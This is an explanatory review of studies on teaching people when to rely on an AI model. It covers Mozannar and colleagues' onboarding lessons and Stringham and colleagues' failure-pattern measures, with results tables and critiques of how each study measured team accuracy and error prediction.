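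Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Some people saw a recommendation beside each of the AI's answers about whether to use it, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them.

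| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | MMLU questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 points, a significant improvement. But the written rules were probably not responsible, because many of them would fit almost any street. One described city streets and highways with "varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage." Other participants had lessons with examples and feedback but no written rules, based on groups of photographs that a different program had found. They got 80.4% right, but the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two kinds of lesson. Practice with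 feedback may explain much of the improvement.

With the language model, the lessons made no difference to accuracy. The recommendations alone seemed to lower it by about five points, but the drop was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5's knowledge far exceeded the participants', so they had little to add. Its answers also came with explanations that sometimes expressed doubt, which may have warned people without any lessons.

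Before they began, everyone, including the comparison group, saw a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on certain kinds of cases. The experiment therefore shows that the lessons didn't help people who had already seen the card, but not that information about a model's weaknesses is useless.

### Which failures are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not helped with a language model. They use the term *failure pattern* for a description of a group of tasks that a model often gets wrong. If a model's mistakes were scattered over hundreds of small groups, nobody could remember all the patterns, and lessons could do little good.

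They use two measures to decide whether a group is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's mistakes that fall in the group, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

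Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 200 wrong.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 40 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Word problems | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.0 |

A warning about word problems would cover most of the mistakes, but the model gets three-quarters of them right, so users who avoided the model for word problems would lose a lot of good answers. A warning about Roman numerals would nearly always be justified but would seldom matter. A warning about fractions would be the best of the three, because the model gets 40% of fraction problems wrong and they account for a fair share of its mistakes.

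Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of questions with an error ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. They grouped questions by labels that people had already given them, such as the school subject or the skill a problem requires. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning about nearly nine-tenths of GPT-4o's mistakes. Grouping by other labels might reveal more patterns, but developers may find fewer simple warnings to give as models improve.

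The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find the known failure patterns. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched those patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's. The table shows the average rating of the best match to each known pattern.

| Method | GPT-4o, school maths | GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health |
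|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a language model all the wrong answers | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Have it contrast wrong answers with right ones | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| Mozannar and colleagues' method | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Cluster the questions with a mapper graph | Not tested | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

A mapper graph shows how groups of similar examples overlap. The researchers checked the scores and found that a description scoring 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important. The simplest method came closest to a 4 overall, and Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25, even in versions that also used the model's written reasoning. These scores are somewhat generous because they count only the best match to each known pattern, with no penalty for false patterns.

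Stringham and colleagues suggest that the earlier lessons may have failed because the descriptions were poor. That explanation is less convincing for the MMLU experiment. Mozannar and colleagues had given their program the subject names, and many of the resulting descriptions were clear, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience." Stringham and colleagues also used the same descriptions in their user study, where the lessons appeared to work.

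### Did people learn to predict the failures?

In that study, 20 participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, and why. After lessons on the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, they went through the same questions again. They did not have to answer the questions themselves.

After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009) and large compared with how much it varied between people (Cohen's *d* = 0.88, where 0.8 is usually considered large). The results differed greatly by subject.

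| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved most on subjects that a description plainly named. Global facts, for example, matched a warning about worldwide statistics and trends. No description covered moral scenarios, but participants seem to have relied on one that listed sociology among the model's strengths. They predicted failure 16 times before the lessons and three times afterwards, so the lessons made them trust the model more on a subject it was bad at. They probably applied a warning about calculations too widely when judging statistics and machine learning.

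The overall improvement is also less certain than its *p*-value suggests. No control group saw the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again. After a pilot with online workers produced many careless or confused answers, the researchers recruited mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The model was already old, and current models have different weaknesses.

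The study's scoring of some questions is also a problem. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants were supposed to recognise this. Their accuracy on these five rose from 0% to 63%, but they hadn't seen any descriptions before the lessons, so they couldn't have known then that none applied. If the overall scores include these questions, they added about 16 percentage points to the average (0.63 × 5/20). The reported improvement was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the others. Much of it may therefore show that participants had learned what the test required.

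### Team accuracy or prediction of errors?

Mozannar and colleagues judged their lessons by *team accuracy*, the share of questions a person answers correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this measure can hide what people have learned. Someone may know that a model will probably get an anatomy question wrong and still use its answer because they don't know the answer themselves. Similarly, readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence, but they did not answer more questions correctly.

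If *a* is the AI's accuracy on a topic and *h* is a person's accuracy without the AI, the person's accuracy changes by *h* − *a* when they stop using the AI for that topic.

| AI right | Person right without AI | Change if the person stops using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| 40% | 25% (guessing among four options) | −15 points |
| 67% | 53% | −14 points |

The last row combines the minimum error ratio of 0.5 with the average score of Mozannar and colleagues' participants when they worked alone. A topic can therefore qualify as a failure pattern even though most people should still use the AI for it. Stringham and colleagues advise users not to use the model for questions that fit a failure pattern. For Mozannar and colleagues' participants, that advice could have lowered team accuracy even if everyone had understood and followed it.

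Team accuracy also depends on what people do with good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz questions. Students followed correct guidance in 131 of them, but still got the answer wrong in 66 of those. A score based only on final answers would make those 66 look like cases of relying on the AI badly.

Asking participants to predict errors avoids these problems but has some of its own. Stringham and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI, and someone who expects it to fail may still reasonably say yes if they can't answer the question alone. Asking how likely the AI was to be right would have separated what people believed from what they would do. Even someone who knows that a model is wrong a third of the time on a topic can't reliably predict whether it will get a particular question right. Giving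 probabilities would let participants express this uncertainty, and researchers could check how well calibrated they were.

How well people predict the AI's errors is a better test of whether a lesson has improved their mental model than team accuracy, which is better for testing whether it has improved their results. An experiment could measure both by asking people to estimate the chance that the AI is right, then letting them use its answer, use their own, or pay a small fee to look the answer up. Mozannar and colleagues did not let participants look answers up, so those who heeded a warning could only fall back on their own answer.
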